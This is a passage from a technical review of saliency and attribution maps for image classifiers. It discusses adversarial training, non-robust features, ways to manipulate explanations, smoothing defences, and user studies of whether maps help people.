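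max L(x + δ, y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The limit ε is the perturbation budget, measured here as Euclidean length with colour values from 0 to 1. With a budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, if all 3,072 values in an image change equally, each can change by only about 0.9% of its range.

Gradient maps may look clearer after adversarial training because the gradient has become more faithful to what the network uses, or because the network now relies on things people can see. It is also possible that neither has happened and the maps only look better.

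Two results suggest that the gradient's appearance is connected with the network's behaviour. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) found the same effect with randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by using random noise instead of worst-case changes. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) tested the reverse and found that training networks to have gradients that match human perception made them more robust.

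### Training on photographs with the wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that ordinary networks rely partly on patterns people can't see. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have average 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if that average stays positive after the worst allowed change to the image. A non-robust feature is useful but not robust.

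Suppose every photograph of a cat contained a chequerboard pattern with an amplitude of 0.002, and every photograph of a dog contained the same pattern with the light and dark squares swapped. Nobody would see the pattern, but it would identify the class perfectly. Turning the cat pattern into the dog pattern changes each value by 0.004. The whole change has a length of about 0.22, well within a budget of 0.5.

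To find out whether CIFAR-10 contains such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which the labels look wrong:

1. Train an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.
2. Take a training photograph, such as a dog, and choose another class for it, such as "frog".
3. Change the photograph by at most 0.5 in whatever way makes the network most confident that it shows a frog.
4. Add the changed photograph to a new training set with the label "frog".
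5. Train a new network on this set and test it on ordinary, unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

In one version, they chose the new class at random. In the other, they always used the next class on the list, so every dog was labeled "frog" and every frog "horse". They also ran the experiment on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | ImageNet, nine classes |
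|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, next class on the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most convincing. A network that learned to recognise the visible animal in that training set would classify every test dog as a frog, and its accuracy would be close to zero. The new network was right 43.7% of the time, so it must have learned a good deal from the small changes, and the patterns it learned must also be present in unaltered photographs.

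The original network chose those changes, but no network altered the test images. They therefore can't encode another network's prediction, which was a concern with Carter and colleagues' sparse images.

In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues filtered the features in the training images. For each training image, they adjusted an unrelated photograph until it produced nearly the same activity in the layer just before a network's classification layer, then gave it the training image's label. They made one training set this way with an adversarially trained network and another with an ordinary one, and trained new networks on each set in the ordinary way.

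| Training method and images | Unaltered test images | Worst changes up to 0.25 | Worst changes up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images matched to the adversarially trained network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images matched to the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

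The third row shows that a network can become fairly robust without adversarial training if the images contain mainly the features a robust network uses. This supports the view that adversarial training changes which features the network relies on. But the experiments don't show how much of an ordinary network's accuracy depends on invisible patterns. The adversarially trained network still reached 90.83% accuracy, so in many photographs the visible and invisible evidence probably point to the same class.

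Ilyas and colleagues conclude that an explanation can't be both faithful and meaningful to people as long as networks rely on non-robust features. Carter and colleagues reach much the same conclusion.

### Replies to the relabelling experiment

Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial changes that fool one network but don't transfer to others, and found that a new network couldn't learn to classify well from them. Some adversarial examples therefore come from quirks of a single network. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that useful non-robust features are one cause of adversarial examples, possibly among several. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that come from blind spots of a particular set of weights.

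Gabriel Goh objected that the small changes may also slightly strengthen robust features, which are those that survive adversarial changes, and that some of the accuracy in the random version may come from them. According to Ilyas and colleagues, he found that this effect could account for a small amount of accuracy. It can't easily explain the accuracy in the next-class version, where the robust features point to the wrong label.

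*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) holds non-robust features to a higher standard, arguing that if they were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone. It concludes that they fail this test. This has limited bearing on attribution maps, because a feature that is useless for every other purpose can still decide how a classifier labels a photograph.

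### Why the gradient changes

Ilyas and colleagues also analyse a case simple enough to solve exactly. Images of the two classes follow Gaussian distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The best classifier is linear, and its gradient points in the direction Σ⁻¹μ.

For example, suppose there are two independent pixels, with μ = (1, 0.1) and variances of 1 and 0.01. Each pixel's average is one standard deviation from zero, so the two are equally informative. But the gradient direction is (1/1, 0.1/0.01) = (1, 10), which makes the second pixel look ten times as important as the first. A person comparing typical images of the two classes would see a far larger difference in the first pixel.

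Adversarial training leaves μ as it is and replaces Σ with

Σ_r = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √(Σ/λ + ¼Σ²)

where I is the identity matrix and λ gets smaller as the budget grows. With λ = 10, the variances become about 1.19 and 0.14, and the gradient direction becomes (0.84, 0.73). The cosine similarity between the gradient and μ rises from 0.20 to 0.82, so the map now looks much more like the difference between the classes.

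Both gradients are exactly right, because the gradient of a linear classifier describes it completely. The robust classifier's map looks clearer because that classifier relies less on a pixel that a small change could flip, so the same map would be wrong for the ordinary classifier.

### Do the brightest pixels matter most?

Real networks aren't linear, so their gradients may also differ in faithfulness. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested this with DiffROAR, a variant of the remove-and-retrain test. They keep the k% of pixels with the largest gradients in every image, set the rest to zero, and train a new network. They do the same with the k% that have the smallest gradients. Then

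DiffROAR = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%

A random ranking scores zero on average, and a negative score means the pixels with small gradients were more useful to the new network than those with large gradients.

For an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the score was negative when fewer than about 40% of the pixels were kept. A ResNet-18 on a ten-class version of ImageNet gave the same result. For adversarially trained versions of both networks, the score was positive at every level below 100%, and it rose with the perturbation budget. With 20% of the pixels, three other convolutional designs scored about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points after ordinary training, but around 15 after adversarial training.

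The pattern is not universal. Ordinary fully connected networks had positive scores on SVHN, although adversarially trained ones scored roughly 10 to 30 points higher with 10% of the pixels. On Fashion-MNIST, the ordinary networks' gradients were mostly no better than a random ranking.

### Could the masks explain the scores?

Newly trained networks can learn to predict the class from the shape of a mask, so mask leakage might affect DiffROAR too. Shah and colleagues argue that the choice of fill has no effect because they alter every image the same way, regardless of class. When they replaced the zero fill with random noise on CIFAR-10, the results didn't change.

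This doesn't rule out leakage, because the same procedure produces different masks for different classes. Noisy pixels also stand out next to smooth ones, so both fills compared in the check may reveal the mask.

Taking a difference cancels some of the leakage. At k = 50%, the top and bottom masks are exact opposites, so they contain the same information about the class, but at 20% they don't. If an adversarially trained network's largest gradients trace a horse, the top mask looks like a horse, while the bottom mask may be a patch of background. The new network could then score well on the top pixels by recognising the horse's shape in the mask. Leakage could also put ordinary networks at a disadvantage if their smallest gradients fell in flat areas such as sky and so outlined the object from outside.

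Shah and colleagues' results without retraining are somewhat reassuring, because a network that never trained on masked images can't have learned to read the masks. The ResNets still showed the same contrast between ordinary and adversarial training. But both kinds of fully connected network passed this version of the test, and Shah and colleagues consider it unreliable when few pixels remain, because the images become too strange. Training a network on the top and bottom masks alone would be a more direct check.

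### The digit and the empty block

BlockMNIST avoids the problem because we know which part of each image determines the label. Each image consists of two 28×28 blocks stacked in random order. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The null block always contains the same square with two diagonals.

Both ordinary and adversarially trained networks reached 99.99% accuracy. Setting the null block to zero changed almost none of their predictions, so Shah and colleagues had good reason to conclude that the predictions depended on the digit. Even so, the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted both blocks, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients highlighted only the digit.

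Shah and colleagues suggest that the gradient for one image also marks places where the evidence appears in other images, and they call this feature leakage. They tested this with BlockMNIST-Top, where the digit is always in the upper block. The gradients of ordinary networks trained on these images highlighted only the digit. Integrated Gradients, LRP, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion behaved like the gradient in all these comparisons, so feature leakage isn't limited to gradients.

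They also prove a version of the result for a very wide network with one hidden layer. In the simplest case, each image consists of ten numbers. One of the first five, chosen at random, is +1 or −1 and gives the label. The other nine are 0. For the classifier with the largest safety margin in their analysis, the gradient has the same size at each of the first five positions and is zero at the last five.

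A simple sum shows why gradients can highlight inputs that contribute nothing to the score. Let f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅, where the signal is x₂ = 1 and the other inputs are 0. The gradient is 1 at all five positions, although only x₂ contributes to the score. This correctly measures sensitivity, since changing any of the other four inputs to −1 would cancel the signal, but it doesn't show which inputs produced the score for this image. Gradient×input would give (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) here, but it wouldn't solve the problem in BlockMNIST, where the null block contains lines and so isn't all zeros.

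The sum is also easy to fool. If an adversary can change every number by 0.35, it can lower the score by 5 × 0.35 = 1.75, from 1 to −0.75. A robust classifier can avoid this by ignoring small values:

f(x) = Σ [ReLU(xᵢ − 0.35) − ReLU(−xᵢ − 0.35)], for i from 1 to 5

After the same attack, the signal is 0.65 and adds 0.30 to the score, while the other four positions add nothing. The gradient at the original image is now 1 at the signal and 0 everywhere else. Shah and colleagues' networks, adversarially trained with the same budget, gave maps of this kind.

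Adversarial training therefore made the gradient better at showing what decided the classification of a given image, which is what most people want to know. It did this by making the network insensitive to small changes elsewhere. This gain in faithfulness doesn't extend to CIFAR-10 networks that had ordinary training. Even a robust network doesn't necessarily rely on what people would, since Carter and colleagues' adversarially trained network still confidently classified sparse specks.

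### Adding the same number to every logit

Networks with identical predictions can have completely different gradient maps, as Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show. Most classifiers first compute a score fᵢ for each class, called a logit, and then turn the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

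Suppose we add the same function g(x) to every logit. Since exp(fᵢ + g) = exp(g) · exp(fᵢ), the factor exp(g) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Logits of 3 and 1 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do logits of 8 and 6. But the gradient of each logit changes from ∇fᵢ to

∇fᵢ + ∇g

Let s be a drawing of a smiley face with one number per pixel, and let g(x) = 100 × Σ sᵢxᵢ, so that ∇g = 100s. If we add g(x) to the logit of every class, the logits' gradient maps will show a smiley face for every photograph, but the network will give every photograph the same probabilities as before.

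*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) altered a VGG19 trained on ImageNet in this way. Maps based on the logits then tended to highlight the upper left corner regardless of what the picture showed, while maps based on the probabilities stayed the same.

Log-probabilities escape the problem because they compare each logit with the others. We have log pᵢ = fᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ), and so

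∇log pᵢ = ∇fᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇fⱼ

Adding g contributes ∇g to the first term and Σⱼ pⱼ∇g to the second. The probabilities add up to 1, so both contributions equal ∇g and cancel. The usual training loss is −log pᵢ, so g doesn't affect its gradient either. Shah and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 test with loss gradients and found the same contrast between ordinary and adversarial training, so a hidden g can't explain the difference.

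This doesn't make log-probabilities safe in general. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding a ripple a·sin(mx) to the loss changes it by at most a but can change its slope by as much as a·m. With a = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but the slope can change by 10. Confident predictions are also a problem, because the formula above can be written as Σⱼ pⱼ(∇fᵢ − ∇fⱼ). If the network is 99% sure of class i, the weights on the other classes add up to only 0.01, so the gradient is close to zero and small irregularities left over from training can dominate it. More than half of the test images in Tomsett and colleagues' experiment were in this range.

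### Better maps from a different network

Nothing in ordinary training controls g, so it is surprising that logit gradients show any structure. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesize that the logits also roughly model what images of each class look like. If exp(fᵢ) is roughly proportional to how common an image is within class i, the gradient of fᵢ shows how to change an image to make it more typical of that class. Such a map would resemble the object but would not show how the classifier decides between classes.

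They tested this on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18. They trained one version with score-matching, which fits the logits to the distribution of the images, another with "anti-score-matching", which makes the fit worse, and a third with a penalty on large gradients. To measure the fit, they generated images from random input by raising a class's logit, then recorded how often a separate classifier recognised the intended class.

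| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score-matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |

The score-matching and gradient-penalty networks had visibly clearer gradient maps, and the anti-score-matching network had the noisiest. The networks ranked similarly in a removal test that replaced the least relevant pixels with the image's mean colour and measured accuracy.

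Srinivas and Fleuret then used all four sets of maps to choose which pixels to remove from the ordinary network's input. The maps from the score-matching and gradient-penalty networks did better than the ordinary network's own. They take this as evidence that the clearer gradients explain more. It could equally mean that maps score well on this test when they leave the object in place, since removing the background first does little harm to most classifiers. Tomsett and colleagues' edge detector did well with the same removal order, although it used no information about the network. Maps from one network can beat another network's own maps on a test of faithfulness, so clearer maps and higher scores don't prove that the maps show what the network being tested uses.

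They also conjecture that adversarial training works similarly to score-matching, which would explain its clearer maps, but they don't test this. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* offers a related explanation, in which gradients look natural when the network is insensitive to changes that lead away from realistic images.

A dishonest developer can also manipulate the gradient most freely in those directions. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that a function defined only on realistic images can be extended to all other images with any slopes we like in the directions that lead away from the realistic ones. For example, if a corner pixel is 0 in every real image, we can add 1,000 times that pixel's value to the logit for "cat". Predictions on real images won't change, but the corner will dominate the gradient map for "cat". Using log-probabilities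 instead won't remove the effect, because only one logit has changed.

### Changing the map through the image

It is also possible to leave the network alone and alter the photograph. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, start with an image x and choose a target map hᵗ, such as the map of a different photograph. They then search for an image x′ that makes the following sum small, while keeping x′ close to x:

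‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

Here h is the attribution method, f is the network's output, and γ sets the weight on keeping the output constant. They tried this on VGG-16 with 100 ImageNet photographs for each of six methods, including the gradient, Integrated Gradients and LRP. In one example, they altered a photograph of a dog so that its map matched a cat's. The maps closely matched their targets, the changes to the photographs were hard to see, and the classification never changed. There is less evidence for CIFAR-10, only two example images and LRP maps on a VGG-16 with about 92% accuracy.

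The ripple from the previous argument shows how this can happen. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.001 sin(1,000x₂). At x₂ = 0 the gradient is (1, 1). If x₂ rises by 0.0016, the score rises by only about 0.001, but the gradient becomes roughly (1, 0). Each gradient map is correct for its own image, but the slope changes too quickly to describe anything larger than the ripple.

Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the change in a normalised gradient map is at most the largest curvature of the surface of equal output, multiplied by the distance travelled along that surface. ReLU networks have sharp kinks, where the curvature is infinite. To limit it, they compute the map with a smooth replacement for the ReLU:

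softplus(x) = (1/β) ln(1 + exp(βx))

A large β gives almost a ReLU, and a small β rounds off the kink. With β around 1, the maps for the manipulated images were close to the original maps again. SmoothGrad had a similar effect but needed 10 to 50 passes through the network. Attacks designed for the smoothed maps were still possible but much less successful.

Whether the smoothed map is more faithful depends on the size of the change to the input. Averaging the gradient over the ripple gives (1, 0). If x₂ changes by 0.1, the score changes by at most 0.002. The averaged gradient predicts no change, which is far closer than the 0.1 that (1, 1) predicts. But a network may respond to the ripple because, like the faint patterns in Ilyas and colleagues' relabelled images, the ripple helps it classify real photographs. Smoothing would then remove part of the evidence the network uses.

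In *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks*, Lim, Lee and Kim (2021) also use many images near the input, looking for a small set of pixels that keeps the network's answer the same across noisy copies. On photographs with adversarial changes, the selected pixels restored the network's original classification, whereas SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients produced maps that looked plausible but were only weakly related to the score. Recovering the right class is useful, but it doesn't explain why the network misclassified the altered photograph.

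### Smoother networks on CIFAR-10

The other option is to smooth the network itself. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 using weight decay to keep the weights small, softplus in place of the ReLU, and a direct penalty on the second derivatives of the output. They did this because if the matrix of second derivatives never exceeds a size H, moving the image along a path of length ℓ can change its gradient map by at most H × ℓ. Computing all the second derivatives would take one backward pass per pixel, so the penalty uses a random estimate that takes much less computation.

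They added Gaussian noise to all 10,000 test images, with a standard deviation between 0.5% and 2.5% of the input range, and compared the maps before and after. In the unmodified network, the maps changed much faster than the accuracy fell. The maps of the modified networks were significantly more stable, and the network with all three changes had the most stable maps.

Random noise is a much weaker test than a search for the most damaging change, so this experiment provides little evidence about deliberate manipulation, although the bound covers both. A stable map also isn't necessarily faithful. A drawing of the image's edges is stable too, and Shah and colleagues point out that a faithful map of an unstable network has to be unstable.

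## What people conclude from a map

A map can be faithful and stable and still not help the person reading it. Researchers can study what readers get from a map by asking them whether it looks right, or by giving them a task with a known answer, such as predicting what the network will do, and checking whether they do better with the map. The two methods often give different results. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies and found that maps often increased people's stated trust in a classifier without improving how well people and the classifier performed together.

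### Agreement under the name of reliability

*Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods* (Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues, 2021) reports three surveys on nine attribution methods. The participants knew about machine learning but had no experience with explanation methods. In one survey, they saw animal photographs that a VGG-16 had misclassified, each with maps for the true class and the predicted class. They rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the maps justified the mistake. Samuel and colleagues call a method's average rating its reliability.

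The rating measures plausibility, because the participants could not know what the network had used. If the network had relied on scattered specks, a faithful map would probably have received a low rating. The rating also does not measure reliability in the psychometric sense.

In another survey, participants saw the maps for the network's four most likely classes and tried to pick the one for the true class. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. In the third survey, they rated whether the maps for five photographs of the same bird species highlighted similar parts. These are the results for four of the methods. FullGrad combines gradients from all the layers.

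| Method | Picked the right map | Maps justify the mistake | Maps highlight similar parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 43.9% | 3.22 | 3.22 |
| Gradient | 31.7% | 3.26 | 3.79 |
| FullGrad | 23.7% | 3.36 | 4.51 |
| Integrated Gradients | 22.2% | 3.11 | 3.82 |

Average "reliability" ratings for the nine methods ranged only from 3.11 to 3.38, where 3 means "neither agree nor disagree". Individual ratings had a standard deviation of more than 1, and Samuel and colleagues report no significance tests. FullGrad had the second-highest reliability and the highest consistency, yet people picked the correct FullGrad map no more often than they would have by guessing. This could happen if FullGrad's maps hardly depend on the class.

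*One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) has the same confusion of names. It describes Grad-CAM's user study as an evaluation of "faithfulness and user trust", although users can't see from a map whether it is faithful. In *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020) asked people directly which explanations they preferred. For every type of input except text, people preferred similar examples.

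### Is the classifier right?

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people to judge whether a ResNet-34 had labelled photographs correctly. Participants saw each photograph with the network's label and confidence. Half the participants judged photographs from across ImageNet, and half judged photographs from Stanford Dogs, a subset of 120 breeds.

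One group got no further help. Two groups saw attribution maps, one from Grad-CAM and the other from extremal perturbation, which searches for the region of a given size that makes the network most confident. A fourth group saw heat maps from a separate network that finds the main object in any photograph without using the classifier. The last group saw the three training photographs of the predicted class that were most similar according to the ResNet-34. Nguyen and colleagues had also tried the gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, but dropped them after a pilot study because the maps were too noisy to be useful.

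| Help in addition to confidence | ImageNet | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Main-object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the three kinds of heat map did not differ significantly. On dog photographs, people given extremal perturbation maps or similar photographs did significantly worse than people given no further help. Grad-CAM, the other attribution method, made no significant difference. Nguyen and colleagues also say that people with maps did worse than the classifier alone. But on unaltered dog photographs, people who saw only the confidence also did worse than an automatic rule that accepted every label above 50% confidence, so letting lay people overrule the classifier on dog breeds lowered performance even without a map.

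These accuracies depend heavily on the choice of photographs. Of the 450 images in each set, the network had misclassified 300, half of them because of adversarial changes. Someone who rejected every label would therefore be right about 67% of the time, more often than any group on the dogs. Suppose an explanation makes people accept an extra 10% of the labels, whether they are right or wrong. If a share p of the labels is right, accuracy changes by

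10 × (2p − 1) percentage points

Accuracy falls by 3.3 points when a third of the labels are right. It rises by 6 points when 80% are right, even though the explanation hasn't helped anyone tell right labels from wrong ones.

Something like this probably happened with the similar photographs. Nguyen and colleagues found that people shown explanations generally accepted more labels, except those shown main-object maps. The group shown similar photographs did badly on the mixed set of dogs, but it came first, with 82.9%, when Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice.

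On ImageNet, the same weighting gave 80.8% for the automatic rule, 84.8% for people shown only the classifier's confidence, and up to 88.8% for people shown heat maps. People beat the rule by about 6 to 8 points with all three kinds of heat map, including the kind made without using the classifier. The benefit therefore may not have come from information about the network. A heat map might have drawn attention to an object that people would otherwise have missed.

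Automatic scores poorly predicted which maps helped. Nguyen and colleagues tested three scores that compare a map with a box that people drew around the object. The scores' correlations with people's accuracy were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for Grad-CAM on the dogs and for extremal perturbation on both datasets. This is evidence against judging maps by how well they cover the object, but it doesn't bear on removal tests.

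### A map that gives away the answer

Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, recruited 43 people with some experience of machine learning and tested whether maps helped them understand a network. In the first task, participants compared a network that had learned to detect buses and trains with one that had learned to detect cars, because its training photographs gave cars, vans and trucks the positive label. They studied 32 examples with both networks' predictions, then said which network was more likely to be right on each of 12 new photographs. In the second task, they saw a photograph with the network's answer and a copy with a large blurred rectangle, and said whether the blur would change the answer.

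Some groups saw maps only with the examples, and others also saw them with the questions. The difference matters because, as Im and colleagues point out, the position of the highlights can reveal the prediction, much as a selection of pixels can encode the class.

The study also included "oracle" maps that deliberately leaked the answer. When participants had to choose between two networks, the map for a network that detected a bus or train highlighted a vehicle, if there was one. If the network didn't detect a bus or train, its map highlighted some other object. When both networks gave the same answer, the more confident one got the brighter map. Participants who worked out this code could always tell which network was right by comparing the two maps.

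| Maps | Choosing a network | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| SmoothGrad, examples and questions | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples and questions | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, examples and questions | 75.6% | 68.1% |

None of the maps made a significant difference after a correction for the number of comparisons. The closest to significance was SmoothGrad's 48.9%, which was 19 points worse than the result without maps. But each group had only about six people, and the 95% confidence intervals extend roughly 10 points either way. Im and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed small improvements, but with intervals this wide, they could have missed fairly large ones too.

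The participants' written comments help explain the oracle's poor results. Its rules were simple, but people read the maps in very different ways, and one concluded that a network was looking for "long horizontal smears". The oracle did help people notice the main difference between the networks. Five of the 12 people who saw it mentioned the false alarms on cars, compared with one of the six who saw no maps. But the oracle group wasn't significantly better at choosing the right network.

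In the blurring task, maps may have distracted people from the easy pattern that blurring a picture didn't turn a "no" into a "yes". Five of the six people without maps described this pattern, but only three of the 24 with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps did.

### How accurate is this classifier?

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with 166 graduates in information and communication technology. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants saw three photographs with maps, estimated a ResNet-50's accuracy on that class, and then predicted which of six other photographs the model would classify correctly. Each participant saw only one kind of map.

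| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Wrong predictions about photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| First place on automatic scores (of 7) | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The estimates were significantly better with Grad-CAM than with the other two methods, although the differences were small. For predictions about single photographs, only the difference between Grad-CAM and LIME was significant. Trust and satisfaction were about the same for all three kinds of map. Guided backpropagation did best on the automatic scores, so the three ways of evaluating maps gave three different results.

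Kares and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM improved people's abilities most. But every group saw maps, so the experiment can't show that any map improved them. A ResNet-50 classifies about three quarters of ImageNet photographs correctly. If the six photographs were typical, someone who always answered "correct" would have been wrong only about a quarter of the time, less often than any group.

They also checked whether maps with better automatic scores led to better estimates. Better scores on a removal test, which deletes the most relevant pixels first, were associated with better estimates for guided backpropagation and LIME. But for LIME, estimates were worse when scores were better on the reverse test, which adds pixels to a blurred image. The number of participants makes these associations look like stronger evidence than they are. The scores varied only between 12 classes, and the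 statistical model allowed for differences between people but not between classes, so one or two unusual classes could have produced the associations.

### Faithful but unhelpful, helpful but unfaithful

Maps help with some tasks. Of the 47 studies in Müller's review that compared maps with no explanation, 55% found a benefit, 30% found harm and 70% found no effect. The shares add up to more than 100% because one study can report several outcomes. The evidence of benefit was most consistent for detecting a bias or a bug, although shortcuts that nobody suspects are harder to find.

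Whether a map helps depends largely on whether the user needs to know where the evidence is. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), 1,150 participants studied examples of a classifier's answers, with or without maps, and then had to predict new answers without maps. According to Müller, maps helped people detect a bias and learn how the network distinguished two similar kinds of leaf. They didn't help people understand why it confused two similar species of fox, presumably because the maps looked almost the same whether the network was right or wrong. Those maps may still be faithful, since the network may rely on the fox's face in both cases.

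In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) similarly found that maps from layer-wise relevance propagation helped people learn some of the features a network was sensitive to, but did very little to help them predict its output for new images.

So whether a map helps people doesn't show whether it is faithful. The main-object maps on ImageNet helped even though they contained no information about the classifier. Müller found that in tasks about the image, maps helped only when the classifier was right, while in tasks about the classifier, they helped mostly when it was wrong. In image tasks, maps may therefore help partly by persuading people to trust the classifier, which is useful as long as the classifier is right. In one of the reviewed studies, maps led even medical experts to see disease in normal images.

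### People and 32×32 images

All these experiments used photographs much larger than those in CIFAR-10. In most of them, people could check an everyday label by looking at the photograph, which is harder at 32×32 pixels. Chan, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2023) did use CIFAR-10, in *Optimising Human-AI Collaboration by Learning Convincing Explanations*. They picked 70 test images, many of them difficult for people and networks, and recruited 32 volunteers. Each volunteer first named the object, then saw the network's answer, and could go through explanations one at a time before giving a final answer.

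The five types of explanation included Integrated Gradients maps, DeepLIFT maps and two kinds of similar examples. For one group, a program called Ardent learned which explanations made each person agree with the network, and showed those first. A second group saw the explanations in random order, and a third saw only the type they had picked as their favourite at the start.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
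| Network alone | 50.0% |
| People's first answers | 72.5% |
| With explanations in random order | 76.1% |
| With their favourite explanation | 75.7% |
| With explanations chosen by Ardent | 83.4% |

Chan and colleagues measure an explanation's usefulness by whether people end up agreeing with the network. This measures persuasion, and persuading people is risky when the network is wrong half the time. People's accuracy still rose from 72.5% to about 76%, so they can't have accepted the network's answers indiscriminately. But no group saw the network's answer without an explanation, and the answer alone might have been enough to produce this increase.

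Ardent's lead over the other two groups is better evidence that the choice of explanation matters, since everyone saw the network's answers. But it doesn't show that attribution maps caused the lead, because Chan and colleagues don't report accuracy for each type of explanation. They do plot what Ardent learned about one volunteer, who was persuaded most by similar examples.

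## Checking maps on larger images and models

Hardly anyone needs an explanation of a classifier for 32×32 photographs. Doctors and engineers look at maps from networks with much larger inputs, which make some checks easier and others harder.

CIFAR-10 photographs mostly show one object that fills much of the frame. A map that only outlines the object may therefore highlight nearly the same pixels as a map that shows what the network uses. A larger photograph can contain several objects, such as a dog, its owner and a sofa, so an experimenter can remove one and leave the others. Jain and colleagues did this with MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with a box around each object. They removed the people from 21,634 photographs and checked whether a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer still found the same other objects. The ResNet-50's answers changed more than the vision transformer's.

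Deleting single pixels is a bigger problem on large images. One pixel covers 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.002% of a 224×224 photograph, where its neighbours nearly always show the same thing. Tests on large images therefore usually delete patches, and the tester has to choose the patch size.

Retraining also takes much more computing time. Jain and colleagues needed around 20 hours on four graphics cards to train a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and 1.5 hours on one card to adapt it to CIFAR-10. Hooker and colleagues' ROAR comparison involved 900 networks for ImageNet alone. At 80 card-hours each, training them would take about eight years on a single card, compared with eight weeks at the CIFAR-10 rate.

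### Blank patches and dropped patches

A convolutional network slides its filters over a complete grid of pixels, so an experimenter can paint over a patch but can't leave it out. A vision transformer first cuts the image into patches, here 16×16 pixels each, and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that records the patch's content and position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so an experimenter can drop 50 of the 196 tokens from a 224×224 image and pass on the other 146, which keep their original positions.

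Jain and colleagues got their crossword-puzzle predictions by blacking out patches of images given to a ResNet-50. They call the effect missingness bias. It also appeared in ResNet-18, VGG-16, Inception v3 and an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and when they filled the patches with the dataset's mean colour, one random colour per image or a random colour for every pixel. The ResNet-50's predictions changed quickly even when Jain and colleagues removed the least salient patches first. Using very large patches reduced the bias, as did blurring patches instead of blanking them. But they could still roughly tell the class of a completely blurred photograph, so blurring leaves some information in place.

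Dropping tokens explains only part of the transformer's advantage. When patches were painted black for both models, the transformer still showed much less bias than the ResNet-50, and dropping tokens reduced its bias further.

Missingness bias also affects the maps themselves if the attribution method removes patches, as LIME does. Jain and colleagues made LIME maps with eight different fill colours and compared the top-ranked patches for every pair of colours. For the ResNet-50, two maps of the same photograph agreed little more than two random maps would. The transformer's maps can't depend on the colour, because dropping tokens removes patches without a fill colour.

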